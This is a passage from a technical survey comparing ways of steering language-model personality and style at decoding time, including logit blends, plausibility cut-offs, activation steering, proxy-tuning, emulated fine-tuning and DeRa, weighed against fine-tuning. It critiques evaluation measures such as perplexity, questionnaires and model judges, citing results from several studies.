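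One alternative to a single compromise is to draw lots. Maximising the product of expected scores here gives the warm comments a 60% chance and the blunt ones 40%. The three can then expect 6 points each and the two can expect 4. Before the draw, everyone's expected score is higher than with the vague paragraph, but afterwards one camp gets nothing. A lottery makes most sense when there are many draws, as when a chatbot answers thousands of people, and much less sense for a statement that a group has to sign once.

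Another reply is that the problem lies in the search rather than the aim. A statement may need to open with a contentious claim and then qualify it, and a program that judges one token at a time will never reach the qualification. Blair and Larson's lookahead is meant to find such statements, though no search can find common ground if none exists.

In many applications, the people don't need to share a text. Each of the five students could receive separate comments, with weights inferred from their own choices, and the conflict would disappear. Where a group does need one text, Blair and Larson recommend treating the output as material for further discussion instead of a binding decision, so that people who find the compromise empty can say so before anyone adopts it.

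## Trait fidelity against fluency

A developer who wants blunter comments can keep raising the weight on bluntness, but at some point the comments turn stilted, repetitive or meaningless. That point is hard to locate exactly because it depends on measurements of trait fidelity and fluency, both of which are uncertain. Trait fidelity is how closely the text expresses the requested traits at the requested strength, and fluency is how natural and coherent the text is.

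### Measuring the trait

Personality questionnaires are the easiest test of fidelity to run. The model rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from one to five, and a scoring key converts the ratings into trait scores. But the answers may not match how the model talks. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tested OLMo-2-13B with a prompt that stated a target score for each Big Five trait. When the model answered with a single digit, its questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the targets. In conversations between two agents with different targets, however, model judges could tell which agent had the higher target only 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Steering vectors on Llama-3-8B produced a correlation of only 0.15 on the questionnaire, but the judges were right 77.3% of the time in conversation. When the questionnaire used conversational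 questions, the correlation fell to 0.65 for the prompted model and rose to 0.45 for the steered one.

A trait classifier estimates the probability that the generated text belongs to a class, such as "angry", rather than the strength of the trait. When Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 from aggressive to calm, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 between two neighbouring settings. Such a drop shows that the text has crossed the boundary between classes, but not how far past it the text is. A classifier may also react to a few words, so a reply that repeats "lovely" forty times could be classified as warm with high probability.

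Model judges can follow more detailed instructions, but their scores depend on the rubric. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rates trait expression on five levels, and the highest, "dramatic", means the text is saturated with markers of the trait. A caricature would score very well, even if a student had asked for only mild bluntness. Scores also need to be compared with those of the untuned model. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that untuned models already score near the maximum for openness, so a method can score well on that trait while changing almost nothing.

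Human ratings are the most direct evidence, since people will read the text, but raters often disagree. In Cho and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was 0.49 for traits and 0.45 for naturalness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging about twenty ratings per dialogue made the scores much steadier, but more raters can't make up for too few dialogues.

### Measuring fluency

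Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token in a passage a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10. If the passage repeats one word and the model gives each repetition a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.1. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the repetitive passage scores far better even though it is far worse text. Averaging also hides isolated mistakes. Replacing one token in a hundred with nonsense that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only from 10 to 11.2.

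Jeong saw these problems in practice when increasing the strength of emotion steering tenfold.

| Model | Perplexity, weak steering | Perplexity, strong steering | Jeong's description of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |

Perplexity fell for both Gemma models, but only one had collapsed into repetition, so the collapse would look like an improvement if perplexity were the only measure.

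One remedy is to measure repetition separately. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) do this in *Contrastive Decoding* by multiplying together the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are unique. They also estimate coherence from the similarity between the prompt and its continuation. Greedy decoding scored well on coherence despite being highly repetitive, because text that repeats one sentence stays on topic.

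Model judges can detect many of these failures if the rubric covers them. The coherence rating in *Anatomy of Post-Training* is a yes-or-no judgment that catches only catastrophic failures, such as endless loops or a failure to address the prompt, so a stilted but readable reply would pass. Ordinary benchmarks can also miss the damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's coherence ratings fell as activation steering grew stronger, and neither knowledge nor fluency tests predicted the decline. An instruction-following test also missed the early breakdowns.

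### Why strong control damages text

Suppose a reference model is about to finish the sentence "Your argument is", and an expert model tuned for bluntness will influence the next word. The blend multiplies the reference model's probability for each word by the density ratio (the expert's probability divided by the reference model's) raised to a power that sets the strength of the expert's influence. A power of one gives the expert's own distribution.

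| Word | Reference model | Expert model | Density ratio | Power of two | Power of three | Power of three, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.80 | 23.0% | 2.8% | 24.6% |
| thin | 49.9% | 58.0% | 1.16 | 48.4% | 8.7% | 75.4% |
| drivel | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20 | 28.7% | 88.5% | 0% |

At a power of three, "drivel" gets 0.001 × 20³ = 8, while "thin" gets 0.78 and "clear" gets 0.26. After these are rescaled to sum to one, "drivel" has a probability of 88.5%, although its probability under the expert alone is only 2%.

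The blend boosts the word too much because, as in the earlier example with negative weights, the boost depends on the ratio of the probabilities, however rare the word is. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is a ratio of 20, even though it is only 1.9 percentage points and could be an accident of imperfect training. The favoured word fits the sentence here, but in other cases the token with the highest ratio is nonsense. Once that token is in the text, every source has to continue from a context unlike anything in its training data, so its next probabilities are probably less reliable too.

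The probability of "Thin", the milder of the blunt options, rises at first and then falls almost to zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar pattern for activation steering in a simplified model. As the strength grows, most trait-related tokens become more likely and then less likely, while only those with the highest log-odds continue to become more likely. This could explain why strongly steered text is often repetitive as well as odd, since the same few words are chosen again and again.

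### The plausibility cut-off

The last column of the table uses a safeguard from Contrastive Decoding, a method designed to improve ordinary text by picking tokens to which a large model assigns much higher probability than a small one does. Li and colleagues noticed that absurd tokens could have the largest ratios between the two probabilities. In a sentence about Barack Obama's birth, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's figure was tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" scored higher than the correct continuation, "1961".

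Their solution is to consider only tokens for which

probability ≥ α · (probability of the most likely token)

where the large model supplies both probabilities and α is 0.1. In the bluntness example, the reference model's top probability is 50%, so the threshold is 5% and "drivel" drops out. Rescaling the other two gives 24.6% for "clear" and 75.4% for "thin", which is clearly blunter than the reference model without being absurd.

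The cut-off also prevents errors when the next token is easy to predict. After the first part of "unicorn", both models give the second part a probability of about 99%, so the ratio is close to one and a worse continuation could have a higher ratio. The cut-off removes every alternative, so the word is completed correctly. In human comparisons, raters preferred Contrastive Decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling.

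The designer of a persona system has to choose which model sets the cut-off for excluding unlikely words. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses the prompted model to set the cut-off in classifier-free guidance, which allows words that suit the prompt but would be unlikely without it. Using the reference model is safer for fluency, but it could exclude the vocabulary that makes a persona distinctive. For example, it could prevent a very blunt supervisor persona from ever saying "drivel", a word such a person might occasionally use.

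The cut-off doesn't stop probability from concentrating too heavily on one of the remaining words. At an exponent of ten, "thin" would have a probability of 97.7% even with the cut-off. The cut-off also applies to one token at a time, so it can't prevent a series of plausible words from adding up to an incoherent paragraph.

### How damage grows with strength

The best way to see the trade-off is to vary the strength of one method and measure both the trait and fluency at each setting. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) does this for classifier-free guidance in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It tests seven kinds of request, including sentiment and length, with guidance weights from 0 to 4. The output was most fluent, as measured by GPT-2's perplexity, at a weight of 0.5 for all seven. For sentiment, perplexity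 fell from 84 without guidance to 31. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, and success at meeting the request had also declined for most tasks because the text overshot. The exact weights may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) varied the strength of a logit blend on TinyLlama-1.1B. The style signal came from tables of which tokens follow one another in *Don Quixote*, news headlines or research abstracts. For *Don Quixote*, a strength of 0.1 improved the match to the book by about a quarter and cut the model's own perplexity from 43.4 to 21.1. At 0.8, that perplexity was above 1,500. No setting improved the match for the headlines or the abstracts.

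The collapse in Ahmed's results may come from a flaw in the published formula and not from logit blending in general, so it is weaker evidence against blending than it appears. The formula adds a multiple of the log of each token's probability in the style table, and leaves tokens that are missing from the table unchanged. Because the log of a probability is never positive, the formula penalises only tokens that appear in *Don Quixote*. If the code follows the formula, increasing the strength pushes the model away from the book. The results fit this explanation, since the share of the output's token pairs that also occur in the book fell from 0.478 to 0.141 at high strength. An ordinary product blend would give the missing tokens a tiny probability and therefore a much larger penalty.

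Yeh and colleagues did not measure fluency in their sweeps of blending strength, but more complete sweeps exist for activation steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 for many kinds of persona. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner than style or formatting. Modest steering can harm fluency much less. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering a Llama model in opposite directions produced trait scores 2.64 points apart on average, while fluency stayed close to the base model's.

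Two methods at the same nominal strength may push a model by different amounts. *Creative Collision* (2026) blended activation vectors for two directors' styles and found that the blends had lower perplexity than either style alone at high strength. The explanation is mostly geometric. If two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of ρ, the length of their equal average is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

When the vectors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the average has a length of 0.71, so the blend pushes the model about 29% less than either vector would. A fair comparison requires lengthening the blended vector to match the original vectors. Similarly, an equal product blend of two opposed personas may read smoothly because the personas largely cancel each other out.

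Some researchers instead compare methods at equal fluency, increasing each one's strength until a judge's coherence score falls to a set level. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for instance, sets this level at 80. The choice of level can change which method scores best. On Qwen2.5-7B, one fixed steering vector scored 74.8 for trait expression at a coherence of 80, and another scored 70.9. When the text had to be as coherent as prompted text, the first vector's score fell to 34.8 and the second's to 52.3. A full curve of trait expression against coherence avoids this problem because readers can choose the level of fluency they need.

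### FATE-5

Cho and colleagues try to keep both trait fidelity and fluency by training for one after the other. In the first stage of FATE-5, a small network converts a target score from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait into a soft prompt, which is 64 vectors placed in front of the input. The language model stays frozen. The network learns from about 46,000 examples, some from BIG5-CHAT and others from Reddit comments by people with known trait scores. It also learns to produce the questionnaire answers that would give the target scores.

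The soft prompt makes the traits clearer but the text less natural. The second stage therefore freezes the small network and trains a LoRA adapter on the language model with DPO. For each of 200 random profiles, the first-stage model writes five candidate remarks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rates how natural each one sounds and estimates the speaker's trait scores, and the program calculates

reward = naturalness − λ · error in the estimated profile

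with λ set to 1. DPO then teaches the model to prefer the candidate with the highest reward over the one with the lowest.

For the main test, two agents with random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic that should bring out one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Evaluators chose the agent that showed more of the trait and rated the dialogue's naturalness from one to five, later rescaled to 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 100 dialogues per method from each of three base models, and 59 people judged ten dialogues per method from Llama-3-8B.

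| Method, Llama-3-8B | Trait accuracy, people | Naturalness, people | Trait accuracy, model judges | Naturalness, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with target scores | 73.3% | 74.4 | 63.7% | 39.4 |
| Steering vectors | 78.5% | 20.2 | 77.3% | 2.6 |
| PsychAdapter, trained vectors added to inner layers | 71.2% | 53.6 | 77.0% | 14.7 |
| DPG, a LoRA adapter generated for each profile | 69.9% | 66.2 | 66.7% | 33.8 |
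| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 75.3% | 43.0 |

Steering vectors made the traits as recognisable as FATE-5 did, but people found the dialogues very unnatural. Prompting produced the most natural dialogues, but the traits were somewhat less recognisable. FATE-5 came close to the best method on both measures.

The model judges scored naturalness 18 to 39 points lower than people did. They also ranked FATE-5 above prompting, whereas people preferred prompting. Across the 50 dialogues that both groups judged, their naturalness scores correlated at 0.84, so the model judges could separate good dialogues from bad ones, but that doesn't make them reliable for close comparisons such as this one.

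Results were mixed on the other two base models. On Gemma-2-9B, the judges scored FATE-5 higher than prompting for trait accuracy (76.3% against 65.3%) but lower for naturalness (39.1 against 54.1). On OLMo-2-13B, FATE-5 scored higher than prompting for both trait accuracy (72.7% against 51.3%) and naturalness (45.4 against 39.8). Steering vectors had the highest trait accuracy on OLMo-2-13B, at 80.3%, but scored only 21.6 for naturalness.

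The human results are less precise than the number of raters suggests. With ten dialogues per method, one dialogue can move trait accuracy by up to ten points, so it could account for FATE-5's entire 5.4-point lead over prompting. Trait accuracy also measures only which agent has more of a trait. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about a fifth of pairs will be within ten points of each other, and raters would have to guess on those pairs even if the system were perfect. Exaggerating every difference would help raters choose correctly but would not give either agent the requested level of the trait.

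Questionnaires test the level of a trait. FATE-5's average error was 8.9 to 12.4 points, depending on the base model, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 for prompting. Always answering with the midpoint would give an error of about 28.9. However, only FATE-5 had trained on questionnaires. The test used different ones, although one of them, BFI-2, is a revision of a questionnaire used in training.

When Cho and colleagues removed parts of the system on Llama-3-8B, the model judges' scores changed as follows.

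| Version | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| First stage only | 71.3% | 37.5 |
| Numeric prompt only | 69.0% | 46.2 |
| Without questionnaire training | 51.3% | 34.2 |
| λ = 2 | 78.7% | 32.5 |
| λ = 0 | 62.7% | 19.4 |

Questionnaire training strongly affected conversation, even though questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how a model talks. Doubling λ raised trait accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered naturalness by 10.5, the trade-off the system was meant to reduce. Setting λ to zero badly damaged naturalness, although it should have favoured it. Without the trait term, the judge's five-point ratings produced so many ties that only 37 of the 200 profiles gave a usable training pair. Compared with the numeric prompt, the full system gained 6.3 points of trait accuracy and lost 3.2 of naturalness, a much smaller improvement than it made over steering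 vectors.

The study shows the trade-off for prompting, activation steering and trained adapters. None of these blends logits, so a product blend could fall anywhere among them. The study also tested each rival method at only one strength. Cho and colleagues chose the steering strength by its loss on held-out text and excluded settings that produced degenerate output, but a weaker setting might still have given more natural dialogue and less obvious traits.

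### Imposing several traits at once

Adding a second trait can damage text more than either trait would alone. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues study this in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), using steering vectors for the Big Five. They make each vector by training a classifier to separate activations for high and low levels of a trait, then taking the direction that best separates them. Each trait has its own layer, so the extraversion vector might act at one layer and the neuroticism vector at a later one.

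The first vector changes the activations before they reach the later layer. The neuroticism classifier was trained only on unsteered activations, so its direction may no longer correspond to neuroticism. The two directions can also overlap from the start. Extraversion and openness were strongly correlated in Hoppe and colleagues' vectors, and Feng and colleagues found that steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness, by 18% of the increase in nervousness.

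Hoppe and colleagues correct for this by training the vectors in sequence:

1. They train the first trait's vector on unsteered activations.
2. They apply that vector at random strengths and record the activations at the second trait's layer.
3. They train the second vector on a mix of these steered activations and unsteered ones.
4. They repeat the process for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors active at random strengths.

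Because the earlier vectors' strengths keep changing, the new classifier can't rely on features they affect. It has to find a direction that separates high from low levels of its own trait at any setting of the earlier vectors. Features that two traits share therefore probably stay with the earlier vector, so the order of training could affect the result.

The main test asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. GPT-4 scored the traits from one to five.

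| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 0.62 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 0.64 |
| Sequence, with random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 0.64 |

The separately trained vectors nearly tripled perplexity while barely changing the personality. Sequential training produced much larger shifts in all three traits and raised perplexity by 46%. The researchers had limited the strength of each vector to keep the increase below 50%, so the combined profile was close to the largest increase they would accept. With random layers, perplexity rose just as much but the traits hardly moved, so text can degrade without a trait becoming much stronger. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense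 reasoning, fell by only 0.02 even for the worst method, so this is another standard benchmark that did not detect the problem.

The trait scores come from short answers to questionnaire statements, and the agent could behave differently in a real conversation. Some answers were caricatures. In response to a statement about having few artistic interests, the steered model called itself "a total diva" who always had to be the star. This didn't address the statement, which was meant to measure openness, a trait the researchers wanted to keep neutral.

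Interference may depend on which traits are involved. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found interference only between traits that models don't show by default but can adopt through steering. Traits that a model already expressed had a stabilising effect. Editing the model's parameters can cause the same problem. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), combining several edits with Steer2Edit, an existing method, brought some of Qwen 2.5's coherence scores close to zero. The paper's own method stayed above 60 on the same 100-point scale.

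In a logit blend, one expert doesn't change another's activations, so this kind of interference can't occur within a single step. But the experts' preferences can still overlap. Suppose the reference model gives an exclamation mark a 10% chance, and the experts for warmth and extraversion each triple its odds. Either expert alone would raise the chance to 25%. Applying both density ratios at full strength multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance to 50%, so the reply may sound hysterical even though each trait is at a reasonable level. With weights of one half each, the chance is 25%, the same as with either expert alone. Weights that sum to one prevent shared habits from compounding, but they also weaken anything only one trait contributes.

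Even without overlap, a combination can be harder to write than either of its parts. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) used the decoding method Ctrl-G to write sentences about people's occupations that had to include certain kinds of trait word. Requiring words of both kinds gave a perplexity of 29.5 under GPT-2 Large, 45% higher than the 20.3 for requiring either kind. Some of that increase may reflect awkward writing. But people also describe an engineer as both driven and caring less often than as just one of the two, and unusual sentences have higher perplexity even when they are well written.

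## Decoding-time control compared with fine-tuning

A blend can reproduce a fine-tuned model exactly if the developer already has that model, because multiplying the reference model's probability by the density ratio gives the tuned model's probability. The method becomes useful when obtaining the ratio takes less compute than tuning the model itself. For example, a developer who can't afford to tune a model with 70 billion parameters could tune one with 7 billion, measure how the tuning changed its next-token probabilities, and apply the same change to the large model. Comparing the result with a large model tuned directly shows how much of fine-tuning this kind of decoding can replace.

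### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used this method to study what models learn at each stage of training. Many researchers supposed that knowledge comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses it. To test this, they combined pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another:

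P ∝ P_large base · (P_small tuned / P_small base)

A base model here is one that has only been pretrained. The ratio serves as the reward, and the large base model is the reference. The formula works token by token, so it only approximates the whole-text version.

They illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented but follow the same pattern.

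| Next word | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 30% | 45% | 1.50 | 40% | 79.8% |
| Beijing | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 5% | 11.1% |
| 1955 | 40% | 5% | 0.13 | 55% | 9.1% |

The large base model contains the facts but tends to answer with the year. The small tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right one. The blend gets the type of answer from the small models and the fact from the large one. The small models' errors cancel only where tuning didn't change them. In this example, tuning made the small model slightly more likely to answer "Beijing" than "Paris", and that error carries over to the blend.

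The experiments used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, with small models of 7 billion parameters and base models of up to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged replies to 256 dialogue prompts and 256 everyday questions on subjects such as science and history. Combining a large base model with small-scale tuning achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model had over a small tuned one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model. A small expert used for a persona may therefore pass on the manner of a good supervisor without the judgement that a larger model would have learned from the same examples.

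Generating each token takes one run of the large model and one of each of the two small models. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, guiding a 70B model with two 7B models takes about 20% more computation than running it alone, while guiding a 13B model with the same pair more than doubles the computation. Mitchell and colleagues made generation nearly 2.5 times faster by drafting several tokens with the small tuned model and then checking them against the full blend. This worked well because the blend's output differed from the small tuned model's at only a few points in each reply. They also combined the changes from different kinds of tuning to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which is close to blending personas.

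### Proxy-tuning

A few months later, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, starting from DExperts. They add the small tuned model's logits to the large model's and subtract the small untuned model's, which is the DExperts rule with α set to 1. In their main test, they guided the base versions of Llama 2 with the difference between the logits of the 7B chat model and the 7B base model.

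| Llama 2 model | Open-ended instructions, wins | School mathematics | Toxic replies | Misleading questions, multiple choice | Misleading questions, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned directly | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B, tuned directly | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

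Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models. This figure overstates the benefit because the untuned model barely responds to instructions, and the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the same gap. Proxy-tuning is worthwhile only if it improves on that small model, and the improvement varies by task. It closed 70% of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models on open-ended instructions, 31% in mathematics, and 27% on the multiple-choice questions.

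On the last test, the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned chat model. Its answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and were almost as informative. The researchers suggest that direct tuning can damage the base model's knowledge, and that leaving the parameters unchanged preserves it.

The results for programming were weaker. With a 7B model specialised in code as the expert, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% of the problems on one benchmark and 50.6% on another. The small expert alone solved 68.9% and 53.6%, so the large model contributed almost nothing. A directly tuned 70B model solved 89.2% and 67.6%. The researchers think the weaker results arose because more general pretraining doesn't help much once a model has specialised.

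Two other findings are relevant to personas. The tokens that proxy-tuning changed most were mainly words that organise reasoning and words of style, which suggests that tone is one of the easier things to transfer. And when the small expert had learned to put its final answer after four hash signs, over 99% of the proxy-tuned models' answers used the same format, although the base models would almost never have done so. The method can therefore transfer an expert's very unusual habits, which would suit a persona with a distinctive vocabulary. It would transfer unusual mistakes just as easily, since the published rule has no plausibility cut-off.

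### Adjusting the strength of finished tuning

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) borrows nothing from a smaller model. It starts with a tuned model and its own reference, and changes how far the tuning goes:

P ∝ P_ref^(1 − λ) · P_tuned^λ

The text comes from the reference model at λ = 0 and from the tuned model at λ = 1. Setting λ to 2 approximates a model trained with half the KL penalty, as in the change from β = 1 to β = 0.5 in the earlier table of replies to the student. The match isn't exact because DeRa applies the rule to each token rather than to whole replies.

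*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* proposes two uses. A developer could set a different strength for each user or prompt, using the base and instruction-tuned versions that publishers such as Meta and Mistral release together. Or the developer could try many strengths on the finished pair and train a new model only within the promising range. In the paper's experiments, this search found good strengths for retraining.

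The second use of blending is to try out a balance with little compute before fine-tuning, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) takes this further. It notes that DeRa roughly doubles decoding time and memory because two full models have to run, so it trains one model to match the blended distribution at every token. The resulting model needs no more time or memory to run than the original, but its balance is fixed again. For developers who still want to adjust the balance, the paper adds a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged, and trains only that layer.

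### Blended text as training data

Li and colleagues used blending to produce a data set, BIG5-CHAT, and then trained models on it. They began with 846,304 Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores. For each trait, they labelled the top third of the posts "high" and the bottom third "low", and tuned a copy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to complete a post from its first five words and the requested level. Each of these five experts then helped LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct write dialogue:

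1. The program takes one of 10,000 social situations from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and keeps the first speaker's line.
2. At each token of the reply, it adds half of the expert's logits to the 70B model's logits and takes the token with the highest total.
3. It does this for the high and low level of every trait, giving ten replies to each line and 100,000 in all.

Greedy decoding depends only on the ranking of the totals, so this is equivalent to a product blend with weights of two thirds for the large model and one third for the expert. Unlike proxy-tuning, the formula doesn't subtract the untuned 8B model's scores, so the expert's general tendencies, including any learned from Facebook, affect the text along with the trait.

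To check the experts, the researchers trained a classifier on the same collection of posts. It recognised the intended level in 80.4% of the posts that the experts completed, and in 59.2% of those that GPT-4o-mini completed when prompted with the trait and the same five opening words. The comparison is limited evidence about blending, because the experts wrote these posts alone, without the 70B model, and the classifier had learned the traits from the same source as the experts. The opening words also put GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage, because they sometimes pointed to the opposite trait. When it could write a whole post on the same topic, its score rose to 78.5%. It beat the experts on agreeableness and neuroticism, tied on extraversion, and fell well behind only on openness, with 65.0% against 82.5%.

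The evidence for the blended dialogues themselves is better. Two graduate students compared 200 of them with replies from the same 70B model given only a prompt naming the trait and level. The students didn't know which system had written each reply.

| Quality | Blend better | Equal | Prompt better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the trait | 50.3% | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| Realism | 47.8% | 42.3% | 10.0% |

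The blend expressed the traits more clearly and sounded more human. However, agreement among the students was only moderate, and the prompt was a single line that a developer could easily improve.

### Training against prompting

The researchers then trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct on the dialogues, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. For DPO, the rejected reply was the one with the opposite level of the trait. The table gives each method's average scores on two questionnaires, the BFI and the longer IPIP-NEO, when the models were asked for high and then low levels of the trait. Scores range from one to five.

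| Method | BFI, 8B | BFI, 70B | IPIP-NEO, 8B | IPIP-NEO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 4.7 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Prompt with keywords | 4.9 / 2.1 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 4.7 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 4.6 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training produces more pronounced traits than prompting. On the 70B model, however, simple prompts such as "You are a person with high extraversion" do as well as training for high trait levels and fall only 0.2 to 0.3 points short for low ones. A prompt with a list of adjectives matches or beats both kinds of training. The researchers set that result aside because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaires. Their objection is fair, but it also means that these questionnaires are of little use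 for comparing prompting with training.

Training did better than prompting on measures that are harder to satisfy with a few adjectives. In new SODA situations, the classifier recognised the intended trait more often in the DPO models' replies than in the prompted ones, although supervised fine-tuning was no better than prompting. Supervised fine-tuning best matched how traits correlate in people. Its distance from the correlations in 619,000 human responses was 1.55, compared with 2.06 for DPO and 2.10 for prompting.

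None of these tests includes the blended decoder that generated the training data, so the paper can't show whether training on the decoder's output is better or worse than continuing to blend. It does show that two raters judged the blend better than a simple prompt, and that models trained on its output express the traits.

#### Effects on reasoning

The same paper measured how personality affects ability on eight benchmarks covering five kinds of reasoning. These are the averages for the 70B model, which scored 54.5 with no personality.

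| Method | High trait levels | Low trait levels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 48.3 | 53.4 |

Nearly all of the apparent gain from supervised fine-tuning on social chatter comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. The untuned model scored 27.0% on it, barely above guessing, while the tuned models averaged over 75%. A capable 70B model is unlikely to know so little about everyday life. It was probably answering in the wrong form, which tuning fixed. Without the commonsense group of benchmarks, the averages are 54.8 for the untuned model and 55.3 and 54.4 for the tuned ones, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning did no general harm.

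DPO lowered benchmark scores for some personalities but not others. With high neuroticism, the model's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 80.6% to 15.2%, while every other DPO personality equalled or beat the original model. High agreeableness cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.5% to 34.3%. The researchers link some of these patterns to human psychology, in which anxiety interferes with thinking. An anxious character might also refuse to commit to an answer, which the benchmark would count as an error. Prompting had similar effects, with GSM8K falling to 26.0% for high neuroticism, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. A blend that makes a tutor sound anxious might also make it worse at checking the student's calculations, but these experiments didn't measure that.

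### Activation steering against supervised fine-tuning

BIG5-CHAT, proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning and DeRa combine next-token distributions, while PERSONA adds vectors to the model's activations. PERSONA offers the most direct comparison between control during generation and fine-tuning for personality. Feng and colleagues tested it on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o rated the replies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from one to five for each end of a trait, and the table adds the two ratings, so the maximum is ten.

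| Trait | PERSONA | Supervised fine-tuning | Prompt with a generated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.69 | 9.87 | 9.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.26 | 9.23 | 9.24 |
| Extraversion | 9.45 | 9.86 | 9.46 |
| Neuroticism | 9.79 | 9.42 | 9.54 |
| Openness | 9.81 | 9.66 | 9.21 |
| Average | 9.60 | 9.61 | 9.43 |

PERSONA scores higher than supervised fine-tuning on three of the five traits, so fine-tuning isn't really an upper bound that PERSONA nearly reaches, as the paper presents it. All three methods score so close to ten that the benchmark barely distinguishes them. The strongest expression of a trait gets the highest score, so the scores don't show whether any method could produce a moderate level on request or how natural the text sounded.

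PERSONA's lead over prompting also depends on a much stronger model. Its vectors come from replies to contrasting system prompts written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the system prompts instead, the average fell to 9.28, below the best prompt's average.

#### Changing personality from turn to turn

A second version of the method predicts, before each reply, how far to raise or lower each trait, then adds the combined vector. In one example, a public defender with a court deadline is invited to lunch. The method raises conscientiousness and lowers extraversion and agreeableness, which changes the reply from a polite apology to "Thanks, but I'll pass this time." Decoding-time control is well suited to this kind of adjustment because fine-tuning a separate model for each mood would be impractical.

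On 800 turns of dialogue, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the steered replies to ordinary ones 73% to 91% of the time, depending on which model was steered. However, the judging prompt printed in the paper puts the steered reply first and labels it as steered. Judges often favor one position, and the label adds to the bias, so these win rates may be too high.

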